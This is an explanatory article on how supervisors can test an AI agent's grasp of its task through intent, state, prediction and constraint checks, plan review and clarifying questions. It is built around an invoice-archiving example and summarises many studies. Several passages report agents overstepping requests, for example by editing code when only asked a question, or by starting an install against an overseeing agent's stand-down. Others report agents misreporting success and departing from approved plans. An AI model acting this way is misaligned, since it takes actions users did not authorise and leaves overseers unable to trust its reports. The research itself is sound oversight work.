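# Checking an AI agent's understanding: state, intent, prediction and constraint feedback for human supervisors

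## What an agent can get wrong about its task, and what a supervisor can ask

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task through a series of actions, using tools such as a web browser, a command line or a database. Most current agents combine a large language model with a harness, the software that assembles the model's context, runs its tools and controls when it continues or stops. The agent's supervisor is the person who gives it the task and can question, correct or stop it. Supervisors mostly write their instructions in ordinary language and leave much unsaid, so the agent settles many details on its own. Sometimes it relies on a misunderstanding, meaning that it represents the task, the situation or the limits differently from how they are.

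A supervisor can look for misunderstandings by asking the agent what the task is, what it believes is true now, what it expects to happen and which limits apply. "Believe" and "expect" are shorthand for whatever an agent's statements and actions presuppose. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) similarly uses "common ground" between people and agents in an operational sense, without suggesting that agents understand things as humans do.

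Suppose an accounts manager tells an agent in mid-November to archive last quarter's paid invoices and email the totals to finance. The agent makes four mistakes, none of which would necessarily produce an error message. It takes "last quarter" to mean the calendar quarter, July to September, but the firm's fiscal year starts in February, so everyone in the office would take it to mean August to October. It believes it is working on a test copy of the ledger, but the ledger is live. It expects the links customers use to open their invoices to keep working, but archiving will break them. It also does not know that invoices under audit must stay where they are.

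### From an instruction to an action

*Prospective Interpretation Risk* (Yang, Deen and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain with four links: the task a sender intends, the message the sender writes, the task a receiver reconstructs from that message, and the action the receiver takes. The paper's senders and receivers are all language models, but the chain applies equally well to a person instructing an agent. An onlooker sees only the message and the action.

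Their example is the question "Who designed this building?", whose answer should be a person's name. A receiver that replies with a profession has misunderstood, because it has reconstructed a different task. If it names the wrong person, it has reconstructed the right task but failed at it, which is an execution error. In the invoice case, archiving July's invoices comes from a misunderstanding, while picking the right invoices and adding them up wrongly would be an execution error.

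Let *p* be the probability that the receiver reconstructs a task other than the intended one, and *q* the probability that it fails at the task after reconstructing it correctly. The chance that it both understands and succeeds is then (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). If *p* is 10% and *q* is 5%, this chance is 85.5%, and misunderstanding accounts for 10 of the 14.5 percentage points of failure. If a misunderstanding causes a loss of *L*<sub>I</sub> and an execution error causes a loss of *L*<sub>C</sub>, the expected loss is *L*<sub>I</sub>*p* + *L*<sub>C</sub>(1 − *p*)*q*, plus any loss from sending the message itself. Asking an agent how it interprets the task can reduce *p*. Greater skill reduces *q* but may not reduce *p*, because even capable receivers can infer different tasks from the same message, as Yang and colleagues point out.

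A supervisor can also miss a misreading because the result happens to be right. Suppose an agent takes "last quarter" to mean the last calendar quarter, when the supervisor meant the last fiscal quarter. If the firm's fiscal year starts in January, the two are the same and the agent archives the right invoices. The supervisor has no reason to suspect a misreading until the agent works for a firm whose fiscal quarters differ from calendar quarters.

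The chain covers only the task, but an agent also acts on what it believes about its surroundings and about what it is allowed to do. Those beliefs come only partly from the supervisor's message. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *AM-Bench*, a set of tests for agents with incomplete instructions, that the relevant information can be in the request, standing guidance, tool descriptions or tool outputs. Even if the accounts manager's message is faultless, the agent may mistake the live ledger for a test copy because a tool has a misleading name.

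An agent usually forms a plan after reconstructing its task and before acting. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study that draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh call the space between what a user asks an agent to do and what it does the "goal-plan-execution gap". The model interprets the goal and breaks it into steps, and the agent carries out the steps through its tools. Each conversion can fail in its own ways. The plan lets a supervisor inspect the agent's reading of the task before anything has changed. But agents revise their plans when they meet errors or fill gaps, so an agent that started out with the right idea can drift away from it.

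An agent can act without having a definite task. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) took points in the middle of real runs and replaced the task description with "xxxx", leaving the history, the current observation and the available actions unchanged. The models could either act or ask for clarification. Some kept acting, and some did so even after acknowledging that the task information was missing. Steady work that looks purposeful is therefore weak evidence that an agent has understood its instructions, because the history and the surroundings can be enough to suggest a next step.

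### What an instruction can leave out

Underspecification is the condition of an instruction that omits, or leaves ambiguous, something the agent needs in order to do the task as intended. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, examined agents' failures on 33 office tasks in a simulated software company and sorted the missing information into four kinds:

- **Goal:** the thing to produce, or what counts as finished. "Write the summary" does not say for whom or at what length.
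- **Input:** the data, file or system to use. "Use the latest dataset" does not say which dataset or where it is.
- **Context:** background that people in the organisation take for granted. "Send the report to the team" does not say which team, or whether to use email or chat.
- **Constraint:** the rules, thresholds or methods to follow. "List top customers" does not say what makes a customer "top".

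Researchers use "constraint" in different senses. Pu and colleagues include ordinary parameters such as a cut-off or a date range. Huang and colleagues count inputs as context and reserve "constraint" for permitted actions, rules on access and approval, and things the agent must preserve. The rule about audited invoices is a constraint in this narrower sense, which is the sense that matters for a constraint check. An agent can break such a rule and still deliver everything its supervisor asked for, so Huang and colleagues score completion (producing the required result) and compliance (keeping within the limits) separately. They also distinguish ambiguous information, such as "last quarter", from missing information, such as the audit rule, which nothing in the message hints at.

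Agents can fill some gaps correctly. Pu and colleagues removed details from tasks in the simulated company and ran agents several times on each of 233 shortened versions. The agents failed every time on 146 of them, had mixed results on 54 and reliably inferred the missing detail on only 15. Removing details had turned the other 18 into different but valid tasks. The method selected details that looked important and hard to guess, so these proportions are weak evidence of how agents handle everyday instructions.

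An agent can still get its task wrong when the instruction is complete. *AgentRx* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed runs, has a checklist that separates agents that misunderstood the user's intent or constraints from agents that never had the information they needed. The supervisor has to correct the misunderstanding in the first case and supply the missing information in the second. Asking the agent what it thinks can expose either problem.

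### How often users correct a misreading

The best figures come from programming, where agents leave detailed logs. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer's objection revealed a breakdown. In 26.95% of these episodes, or roughly 4,300, the agent had misread what the developer wanted. That is about one misreading for every five sessions, though a single session can contain several. Many were reasonable guesses at a loose request. One agent took "pagination" to mean infinite scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages. In 44.10% of the misreadings, the developer had left an important gap in the instruction.

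In the same study, whose categories can overlap, agents misjudged the code, the state of the system or its technical behaviour in 11.56% of episodes, often because they acted before gathering enough information. They violated an explicit constraint in 38.33% of episodes. Tang and colleagues attribute 73.68% of these violations to a failure to follow an instruction that the agent had clearly received, so most of them do not look like misunderstandings. An agent that fails in this way might state the rule correctly when asked and still break it afterwards.

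These counts cover only problems that developers complained about in the conversation, so they miss any that developers fixed without comment or never noticed. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader measure, using logs that partly overlap with those of Tang and colleagues. Users of the coding agent Claude Code pushed back after about 46% of prompts and interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. Pushback includes reports of plain bugs, so misreadings make up only part of it.

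Corrections can be underspecified too. *LiveAsset* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 331 corrective or clarifying messages from such logs. In 135 of them, the user pointed out something wrong without stating what result they wanted. The agent then has to reconstruct the task again, still from incomplete information.

### Four checks

A supervisor who wants to find a misunderstanding earlier can use four checks, each of which compares the agent's answer with something different.

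| Check | Question to the agent | Compare the answer with | Answer in the invoice case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | What do you take the task to be, and how will you do it? | What the supervisor meant | "Invoices from July to September" |
| State | What is the case now, and what have you done so far? | The actual system | "I am working on the test copy" |
| Prediction | What will this action, or the whole task, bring about? | A trial run or the result | "Customers' links will keep working" |
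| Constraint | Which limits, permissions and approvals apply? | The rules in force | A list with no mention of audits |

The checks do not match the four kinds of missing information one for one. If the instruction leaves out an input, such as the name of a ledger, the supervisor may discover the gap when the agent describes its plan or when it reports where it is working. The agent can hold the false belief about customers' links even if the instruction has no gaps, because it does not know how the archive behaves.

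Much of the division goes back to Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report from the US Army Research Laboratory about what the operators of robots and unmanned vehicles need to see. They started from Mica Endsley's 1995 account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, comprehends what they mean together and projects what will happen next. Their model has three corresponding levels of information about an agent:

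- Level 1 covers its current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions.
- Level 2 covers its reasoning, and the constraints it considers when planning.
- Level 3 covers its projections: likely consequences, chances of success and the uncertainty around them.

Prediction checks draw on level 3 and constraint checks on part of level 2. Level 1 combines the agent's goals and its current state, but a supervisor has reason to separate them, because only the supervisor can say whether a goal is the intended one, while anyone with access can look up which ledger the agent has open. Endsley's levels build on one another, but Chen and colleagues treat theirs as separable, so an operator in a hurry might look only at the proposed action and its projected outcome. By the same reasoning, a supervisor can use any one of the four checks alone. Chen and colleagues also expected more information to lower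 an operator's trust in an unreliable agent, and later experiments tested this by showing operators different levels.

The 2014 model focuses on what an interface displays to the operator more than on whether the agent has understood the operator. A later paper, *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, extends it to transparency in both directions. Bansal and colleagues also cover both directions in a list of twelve communication problems. Users have to convey what the agent should achieve and which preferences it should respect. Agents have to convey what they are about to do, what they are doing, what side effects they have caused and whether they have reached the goal. In one example, an agent plans a business trip as a holiday and books a resort far from the meeting. Bansal and colleagues make the basic case for an intent check, arguing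 that stating a goal is not enough because the agent may misunderstand or ignore it, so users need a way to verify the agent's understanding as well as its actions.

A related scheme, *ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), lists six capabilities that an agent should have. One is to confirm the user's "goal, context, and constraints" when uncertainty about them could change the outcome, and another is to track and report progress. None of these works sets out exactly the four checks in the table. The table regroups their categories by what a supervisor can compare an answer with, and its division is not an established scheme.

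### Self-report and outside evidence

An agent's answer to any of these questions is a self-report. Outside evidence is what a supervisor can read from the environment without relying on the agent's account, such as files, database records, action logs or the outcome of a trial run. The distinction matters because self-reports are often wrong. In 22.58% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues collected, the agent misreported its own work, typically by announcing success too early.

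A task used by Huang and colleagues shows how much outside evidence can add. An agent must set the access permissions on a directory and produce a file recording them. The file alone does not count as completion. The evaluator also looks for the prescribed configuration and validation steps, and it checks the action log for whether the agent opened a prohibited source of credentials. If it did, the agent fails on compliance even if the final permissions are correct.

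A correct output can mislead, just as a confident report can. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to compare the average speed of all the fruit flies with a light on and with it off. Its figures fell within the accepted range, but when the researchers reviewed its method, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. Passi and Singh conclude that builders should give users usable records of what an agent did, and that asking the agent to explain its reasons is a poor substitute.

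Supervisors still need self-reports for some checks. At the start of a job, no file records how the agent has interpreted the task, so a supervisor checking intent has to start with what the agent says and then look for confirmation in its plan and first actions. Even the experiment by Yang and colleagues, which measures task reconstruction with separate probes, does not directly observe the task a receiver infers while working. A state check needs both the agent's report and evidence from the system. A supervisor can detect the misunderstanding about the ledger only by comparing the connection settings, which show that it is live, with the agent's answer, which shows that the agent believes otherwise.

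### Who starts the exchange

A supervisor starts a check, but an agent can also start an exchange by asking a clarifying question, which asks the supervisor to supply missing information or clear up an ambiguity. To do so, the agent needs some sign that information is missing or ambiguous. The agent in the invoice case has a reasonable reading of "last quarter" and no sign that another exists, so it may never ask. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues analysed, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

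Checks that the supervisor starts can work even when the agent doesn't recognise its own uncertainty, but the supervisor has to think of the right question and recognise a wrong answer. The accounts manager would probably see at once that "July to September" is wrong, but may never think to ask about customers' links.

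## Intent checks: asking the agent to restate the task and show its plan

An agent can answer an intent check by restating the task, listing its assumptions or submitting a plan for approval. Each form exposes different mistakes, and an agent can pass any of them and still do the wrong thing.

People who work with agents want this kind of exchange. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals, all early adopters of AI, to write a brief for a long project twice, once for a colleague and once for an AI system. The briefs for the AI were much more rigid and detailed, because participants expected it to start immediately and continue even when something was unclear. They would have preferred a system that pauses to question and clarify the request before acting. The study is evidence of what users want, but it didn't test whether pausing helps, because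 nobody ran the briefs.

### Restating the task

A restatement takes one exchange. The supervisor gives the instruction, asks the agent to describe the task before taking any action, and compares the description with the intended result.

Suppose the accounts manager does this and the agent replies that it will archive last quarter's paid invoices and email the totals to finance. The manager takes "last quarter" to mean August to October and approves, but the agent still means July to September. It would have given the same reply under either reading, so the reply doesn't show which one it is using. If the agent replies that it will archive invoices from 1 July to 30 September, the manager can see the mistake.

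The difference can be put in numbers. As before, *p* is the probability of a misreading. Let *m* be the chance that an agent with the wrong reading gives an acceptable answer, and *c* the chance that an agent with the right reading does. The remaining risk is the probability that a misunderstanding is present after the agent has passed the check:

*pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)*c*)

When the agent repeats the instruction's words, *m* equals *c* and the remaining risk is still *p*. Suppose instead that the supervisor requires the agent to state dates, and that an agent with the right reading always passes while one with the wrong reading passes 5% of the time, perhaps because it names the right dates and then filters by others. If *p* is 10%, the remaining risk falls to about 0.6%. These values are illustrative, but they show that the check depends on *m* being much smaller than *c*.

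A supervisor can lower *m* by asking the agent for details the instruction did not contain, such as dates, file names, a count of the items affected or the condition for stopping. This can reveal ambiguities nobody had thought of. For example, to restate "last quarter's paid invoices" precisely, the agent has to choose between invoices that customers paid during the quarter and invoices that the firm issued during the quarter and customers have since paid.

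Restating the task would reliably expose only one of the four mistakes in the invoice case, the wrong quarter. The agent could restate the task correctly and still be wrong about the ledger, the links and the audit rule.

### Repeating and explaining among people

Aviation and medicine use different versions of this check. A pilot reads a clearance back to the air traffic controller, who listens for errors such as a misheard altitude or runway. Near-verbatim repetition is enough because clearances consist largely of numbers and standard phrases that both sides understand in the same way. In teach-back, a clinician asks a patient to explain in their own words what to do, for example when to take a medicine and when to stop, and explains again if the answer is wrong. Teach-back is the better model for an intent check. An agent receives an instruction exactly as the supervisor typed it, so a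 read-back would catch few errors, at least until a long session pushes the instruction out of the model's context.

Armies have a harder version of the problem, because a subordinate may have to act on an order after circumstances have changed. Commanders therefore state their intent as well as their plan. *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*, an article by US Army officer Lawrence Shattuck, describes a test of how well this works. The study covered four battalions, with four company commanders in each. Every company commander responded to two situation reports, for a total of 32 episodes. The battalion commanders first said how they expected their subordinates to respond and later judged the actual responses.

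The trained officers' responses matched their own battalion commander's intent in 17 of the 32 episodes (53%). Three of those matched only by coincidence, so the subordinate had apparently understood the intent in 14 (44%). Yet the written statements of intent had contained enough information to help with both reports. A summary of Shattuck's *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems* gives a lower figure, 34% of situations, so the exact rate is uncertain.

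Shattuck's method suggests posing a case and asking the agent what it would do, instead of asking it to describe the task. For example, the supervisor could ask, "The firm issued an invoice on 5 October and the customer paid it on 20 October. Will you archive it?" An agent that takes the period to be July to September would have to say no. The supervisor needs to pick a case where the plausible readings of the task lead to different answers. An invoice from August wouldn't show which reading the agent has.

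A sample of the output can serve the same purpose. Petridis and colleagues suggest that agents produce rough drafts early so that users can work out what they want. If the agent drafted an email to finance with totals for July, August and September, the accounts manager would see that it had the wrong quarter, without anyone having to ask about dates.

### Measuring the risk of a misreading

Yang and colleagues set out to estimate the probability of a misreading before anyone sends the message. They call it prospective interpretation risk and define it as

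P(*Z*<sub>R</sub> ∉ *Z*\* | *m*, *z*\*, *x*, *R*)

Here *m* is the message, *z*\* the intended task, *x* the context and *R* the receiver. *Z*<sub>R</sub> is the task the receiver infers, and *Z*\* is the set of tasks equivalent to the intended one. Under this definition, the risk depends on both the message and the receiver.

Nobody can observe *Z*<sub>R</sub> directly, so the researchers showed each message to the receiver in a separate call and asked it to choose the task the message requested. The options were the intended task, a similar but different task, and "None of these/unclear". Either of the last two counted as an error. To train their predictor, they repeated the probe six times for each message and receiver, varying the wording and the order of the options. The receivers were five open-weight models, and the test messages were 6,629 short factual questions.

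Error rates on the same messages ranged from 1.7% for Qwen3.6 to 10.7% for Nemotron-3 Nano. Most of Nemotron's extra errors involved the option listed last, so part of the gap reflects how that model handles multiple-choice tests.

Yang and colleagues then trained a small model to predict these errors. Telling it which receiver would get the message cut its calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed error rates, by 68%, from 0.032 to 0.010. Adjusting a predictor that lacked this information to each receiver's general error rate achieved 93% of the same improvement. Knowing the receiver hardly helped the model pick out which messages that receiver would misread. A supervisor who knows which model is doing the work therefore has a better idea of how often to expect misreadings, but not of where they will occur.

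The predictions also guided a rewriting step. For each of 1,579 new questions, another model produced four rewrites aimed at the riskiest features of the wording, and a separate check discarded any that changed the task. The system then sent the version with the lowest predicted risk. This cut probe error by 44%, from 4.16% to 2.31%, while a generic rewrite cut it only to 3.85%. In 97% of the messages it changed, the system kept the original question and added a line stating the required output. This helped all five receivers, and knowing which one would get the message made almost no difference to the choice of wording. A supervisor can do the same with any agent. For example, the accounts manager could add that the email should give a total for each of August, September and October, which specifies the output and makes clear which quarter the manager means.

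The study's main limit is that it ran the probe and the work in separate calls. A receiver might choose the right description when it sees the options, then infer something else when it sees only the message. The options may also change how it reads the message. About a third of the probe errors accompanied a correct answer in the separate execution call, which gives some reason for caution. Rewriting reduced failed answers by only one percentage point, from 59.33% to 58.33%, though most of those failures had nothing to do with interpretation. In a further test, more of the actual answers followed the intended task after rewriting, so the repair seems to carry over to execution. The study tested only single questions, and an agent that works for an hour has many more chances to depart from its first reading.

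When a supervisor asks for a restatement in the same conversation as the work, the answer stays in the agent's context and may steer what it does next. This makes the answer less useful for measuring the agent's understanding, but possibly more useful for correcting it.

### Listing assumptions

In an assumption list, the agent writes down the claims it is relying on that the supervisor did not state and the agent has not verified. The supervisor checks each one against the facts. This form is the most likely to expose the mistake about the ledger, because the accounts manager can immediately reject "I am working on the test copy". "Customers can still open archived invoices" would expose the problem with the links, and "All paid invoices may be archived" might remind the manager of the audit rule.

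However, the agent can list only the assumptions it recognises. If it has never considered what archiving does to customers' links, it will not list that point. Asking for more entries does not fully solve this, because a supervisor may skim a long list and miss a false assumption.

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) proposes a standard that helps to decide what belongs on the list. An instruction takes certain claims for granted. "Cancel my reservation", for example, presupposes that there is only one. An action is licensed if every such claim reaches one of three states before the user loses the chance to object:

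- **Settled:** what the agent has observed shows that the claim holds, as when a search that lists every reservation returns one.
- **Resolved:** the agent raised the claim as an open question, and the user decided it in favour of the action or authorised the action as it stood.
- **Disclosed:** the agent told the user about the claim while the action could still be undone.

In the invoice case, "last quarter" presupposes that only one quarter fits the description. The agent could check the firm's fiscal calendar or ask which quarter the manager means. If archiving is reversible, it could also archive the invoices, report the date range and offer to restore them. However, a customer may run into a link broken by the archiving before the manager reads the report.

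The standard shortens the list because the supervisor doesn't have to review claims the agent has already settled. It also gives the agent a reason to look before asking. But it covers only the assumptions behind the instruction, so it may not expose the false belief about customers' links.

### Submitting a plan for approval

In plan review, the agent examines the files and systems it will use, writes out its planned steps and stops. The supervisor approves, edits or rejects the plan before the agent changes anything. In reviewing the plan, the supervisor checks that each step is acceptable and looks for missing steps.

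The plan in the invoice case might be to open the ledger called "main", select invoices from 1 July to 30 September, move them to the archive and email the totals. The manager can see from the date filter that the agent has the wrong quarter. The manager can also see which ledger the agent will use, but not that the agent believes it is a test copy. The other two mistakes are harder to find because the plan includes nothing about links or audits. The manager would have to know already that archiving breaks links, and notice that there is no step to exclude invoices involved in audits.

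*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan review with 248 online participants. Each person worked through six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting alarms and planning a trip, with an agent that ran on GPT-3.5-turbo in a simulated environment. Some participants had to accept the agent's plan unchanged, while others could add, delete, rewrite or split its steps. Within each group, some let the agent run by itself and others approved or corrected each action. Three of the six initial plans had flaws.

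Editing made the plans slightly worse on average. On a five-point scale, mean quality was 3.8 without editing and 3.6 or 3.7 with it. All three correct plans lost quality, and so did one of the flawed ones. Only the plan for exchanging currency clearly improved. The agent had put two transactions into a single step and then carried out only one of them, so nobody who had to accept the plan got a correct result. Of those who could edit it, 10% to 13% got a correct result. Across all six tasks, the agent produced a correct result in 47% to 56% of cases, with no significant overall difference between conditions. The highest figure came from participants who could both edit the plan and correct the actions.

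The researchers also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. They counted trust as calibrated when someone trusted a correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. Trust was calibrated about 50% of the time in every condition, and editing the plans did not raise that rate. Participants mostly trusted whatever they were shown. Among those who could not edit the plans, 81% to 97% trusted the correct ones, depending on the task and condition, but no more than 21% distrusted any of the flawed ones. Editing also made the work more mentally demanding and more frustrating.

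These results are discouraging for plan review, but they do not apply directly to a supervisor using a current agent. The experiment used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is long out of date. The flaw in the currency plan broke the experiment's formatting rule of one action per main step and had little to do with how the agent understood the request. The participants were also checking plans against a written description of someone else's task. An accounts manager who knows which invoices the office wants archived should find it easier to spot the wrong dates. The general tendency to accept a plausible plan is harder to dismiss as a product of the experiment.

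Even when a plan had the top quality score, the agent carried it out correctly only 66.7% of the time. The plan for the trip was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. It succeeded in 3% to 6% of cases on its own and in 22% to 23% when participants could correct its actions.

### Whether agents follow their plans

Approving a plan protects the supervisor only to the extent that the agent follows it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three language models write plans and then carry them out one action at a time. The plan stayed in the model's context, but nothing forced the model to follow it. A rule-based program counted a plan as followed if the model took every step the program could score, in the stated order, even if it took other actions in between.

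The models followed their plans in 12% to 45% of runs on simulated household tasks, software repairs and website tasks from a benchmark called Mind2Web. (The paper's abstract gives the range as 22% to 45%, but its detailed results include a figure of 12%.) On WebArena, another set of website tasks, the range was 42% to 68%. The models followed longer plans less often. In the household tasks, they kept to 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones.

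Some of these departures would not matter to a supervisor, because a run fails the test even if the agent only skips a step that turned out to be unnecessary. Judging whether an agent has followed a plan is also hard. Two people who judged 100 of the household runs agreed only modestly with each other (a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the program agreed with them about as well. The figures are better evidence that agents often depart from their plans than of how often those departures are harmful.

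*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined plans given to a coding agent, analysing 21,120 runs with four different models. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the code and validate the fix. The paper's compliance score multiplies three quantities and takes the cube root: the share of the plan's phases that the agent carried out, the share it carried out in the right order, and a factor that falls as the agent adds phases of its own. Because the quantities are multiplied, an agent cannot make up for skipped phases by avoiding extra ones.

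Compliance varied by model and was 13% lower on average on a harder set of problems. GPT-5 mini tended to skip the reproduction test when the problem was easy. Some departures came from habits the models had apparently learned in training. When the researchers removed the reproduction phase from the plan, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often carried it out anyway. When they moved it after the fix, Devstral-small still did it first. A supervisor therefore cannot assume that an agent will skip a step deleted from its plan. If the accounts manager strikes out "move invoices to the archive" while looking into the links, it would be safer to add an explicit instruction not to archive anything yet.

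Reminding the agent of its plan every five steps improved the success rate of all four models, though it raised compliance with the plan for only one and left it about the same for the others. This fits the explanation that a plan loses influence as file contents, error messages and earlier reasoning fill the model's context. But agents did worse with a bad plan than with no plan, so reminders are useful only if the supervisor has approved a sound plan.

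Software can also enforce a plan. Oota and colleagues built harnesses that send the agent its steps in the declared order, so that it cannot jump ahead. For the DeepSeek model, success on the household tasks rose from 48% with an unenforced plan to 84% with a harness that hands subgoals to separate workers. It reached 92% with a harness that tries several plans and keeps the best result, though this one benefits from extra attempts. Even with a fixed plan, the models completed every step in only 54% to 73% of the household tasks before they ran out of their allotted actions. Enforcement also does not ensure that the agent carries out each step as the supervisor understood it. For example, "Select last quarter's invoices" is still ambiguous when it is a step in an enforced plan.

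### When the agent reads a question as permission

Intent checks carry a risk, because an agent may take a question about the work as a request to do it. In one session that Tang and colleagues analysed, a developer asked, "why is slide 2 showing landscape". The agent assumed that landscape was wrong and changed the slides to 4:3. The developer then explained that the whole presentation should have been 16:9 landscape. Agents went beyond the request in 10.20% of the episodes in that study, and treating a discussion question as permission to change code was one of two recurring patterns.

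Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested for this. They took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one off partway and had a language model continue it in the user's role. In one test, the simulated user asked only "how" and "why" questions and never requested a change. Kimi K3 changed files in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. These counts include edits to comments and documents as well as to working code. A human reviewer checked 10 of the verdicts and disagreed with 3, each time because the edit did not affect how the program behaved. The rate of consequential changes is therefore lower, but one agent, when asked whether a feature was feasible, built it and reported that it was feasible.

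The accounts manager could trigger the same behaviour by asking, "How would you archive last quarter's invoices?" It is safest to ask while the agent has only read access, so that it cannot change the ledger if it misreads the question.

Approval can be ambiguous too. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an incident that began when a lead researcher asked an agent whether it had any insights from the day. The agent recommended installing a tool. The researcher replied "continué", which in that person's bilingual usage meant "keep talking". The agent answered that it would proceed with the researcher's approval and began the installation in the same turn, although a second agent with an oversight role had told it to stand down. A restatement works as a check only if the agent waits for a reply, and this agent stated its mistaken interpretation without leaving time for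 anyone to object.

*Authorization Closure Graph* (2026), a design for customer-service agents, makes approval much more specific. If a customer explains why they want to cancel a booking, the system records the reason but does not treat it as permission to cancel. It presents the exact action and its consequences separately, and the customer must reply with an exact "CONFIRM" to authorise them. Software outside the agent writes this request from the proposed action and the current records, so the agent cannot describe the action misleadingly. Each confirmation covers one execution, and any change to the action or its consequences requires a new one. This also deals with drift from an approved plan, because the customer approves the action that is about to happen rather than a description written at the start. However, it causes more interruptions, and a supervisor who has to confirm hundreds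 of archived invoices one at a time may soon stop reading the requests.

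## Clarifying questions: when agents ask and when the answer still helps

A clarifying question helps only if the agent notices a gap in its understanding, decides the gap is worth interrupting the supervisor for, and gets the answer while the work can still change.

### When a question is worth asking

Decision theory offers a rule for this choice. The value of information is how much better the best decision is expected to turn out if the agent gets an answer first. For a question *q*, it is

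VOI(*q*) = E<sub>answer</sub>[max<sub>a</sub> E(*U*(*a*) | answer)] − max<sub>a</sub> E(*U*(*a*))

Here *U*(*a*) is how good the result of action *a* is, and E is an average over the possibilities the agent considers, weighted by their probabilities. The first term is the expected *U* of the best action after the agent gets the answer, and the second is the expected *U* of the best action now. An answer that could not change the agent's action has no value.

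*Value of Information* (2026) applies the rule to language-model agents. The agent estimates the value of several candidate questions, each with a fixed set of possible answers, and subtracts a penalty for asking. It then asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question has a positive net value. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) similarly uses expected regret to study how people choose between asking and acting.

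Suppose the agent in the invoice case assigns a probability of 0.7 to the calendar quarter and 0.3 to the fiscal quarter. A wrong reading takes 60 minutes to repair, and a question takes the accounts manager 2 minutes to answer. If the agent acts on the more likely reading, the expected repair time is 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes. Asking therefore saves an expected 16 minutes, and it would be worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 2/60, or about 3.3%.

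Now suppose the agent is 99% confident that the calendar quarter is meant. It expects to lose only 0.6 minutes by acting, so it doesn't ask. It archives the wrong invoices, and the office loses an hour. The agent applied the rule correctly to a bad estimate. If it were right in 99% of such cases, skipping the question would be sensible. If it is right in only 70% of them, skipping the question wastes 16 minutes on average, and the agent can't detect this loss from its own calculation. An agent that decides when to ask will therefore not ask about the misunderstandings it is confident in.

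Higher stakes help only partly. If a mistake wasted 600 minutes, the expected loss at 99% confidence would be 6 minutes and the agent would ask. But an agent that takes the live ledger for a test copy will estimate that mistakes waste almost no time. It also assigns zero probability to the rule about audited invoices, so it wouldn't ask about that rule however high the stakes were.

Vague wording makes this worse. To create incomplete instructions, Pu and colleagues deleted some details and replaced others with vague phrases such as "the file". The vague phrases often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, while deleting a detail completely could make the gap easier to notice. "Last quarter" is similarly vague.

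### How often agents ask

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave three models a tool for asking the user questions and ran each model 100 times on incomplete office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The researchers call these sessions unscripted, but they told the models in the prompt that the task might be missing critical information and that they should use the tool to get it. Rates could well be lower without that hint.

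The rates also vary a lot with the set-up. Pu and colleagues tested the same three models in the same simulated company and found that the models asked questions in 87%, 79% and 32% of runs. On software repairs, they asked in 81%, 11% and 0%. A model's asking rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the kind of task and the wording of the prompt.

An agent can ask many questions without asking about the facts it needs. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 software and database tasks and withholds from each three to five necessary facts that the agent can't guess or look up. A language model playing a knowledgeable colleague supplies a fact only when a question targets it. The benchmark reports pass@3, which counts a task as passed if at least one of three runs succeeds. This measure is generous, since an agent with an independent 40%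 chance of success on each run would pass about 78% of tasks (1 − 0.6³).

Claude Opus 4.6 passed 90.7% of the database tasks when it was given all the facts, but 39.3% when it had to ask for them. GPT-5.4 fell from 86.0% to 17.3%. On the software tasks, Opus fell from 69.1% to 9.4% and GPT-5.4 from 67.3% to 1.3%. Failure is much more likely when a task has several hidden facts. Opus asked about 61% of the hidden facts in the database tasks, and an agent that asks about each of four facts with that probability, independently, asks about all four only about 14% of the time.

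The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs without noticing that they lacked information, as in the 99% example. Opus often noticed that something was missing. In 45% of one class of its failures on the database tasks, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. The value-of-information rule does not cover this case, because the agent has the uncertainty that should prompt a question but does not ask.

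Newer models do much better. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard in early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 79.67, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77.33 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65.32. The scores appear to be percentages of tasks passed. They may not be strictly comparable with the paper's results, since Opus 4.6 now scores 38.33 but averaged about 24% in the paper. But GPT-5.4 still scores about 10, so a change in the test is unlikely to explain most of the improvement. Here too, the prompt tells agents that a colleague is available and when to ask.

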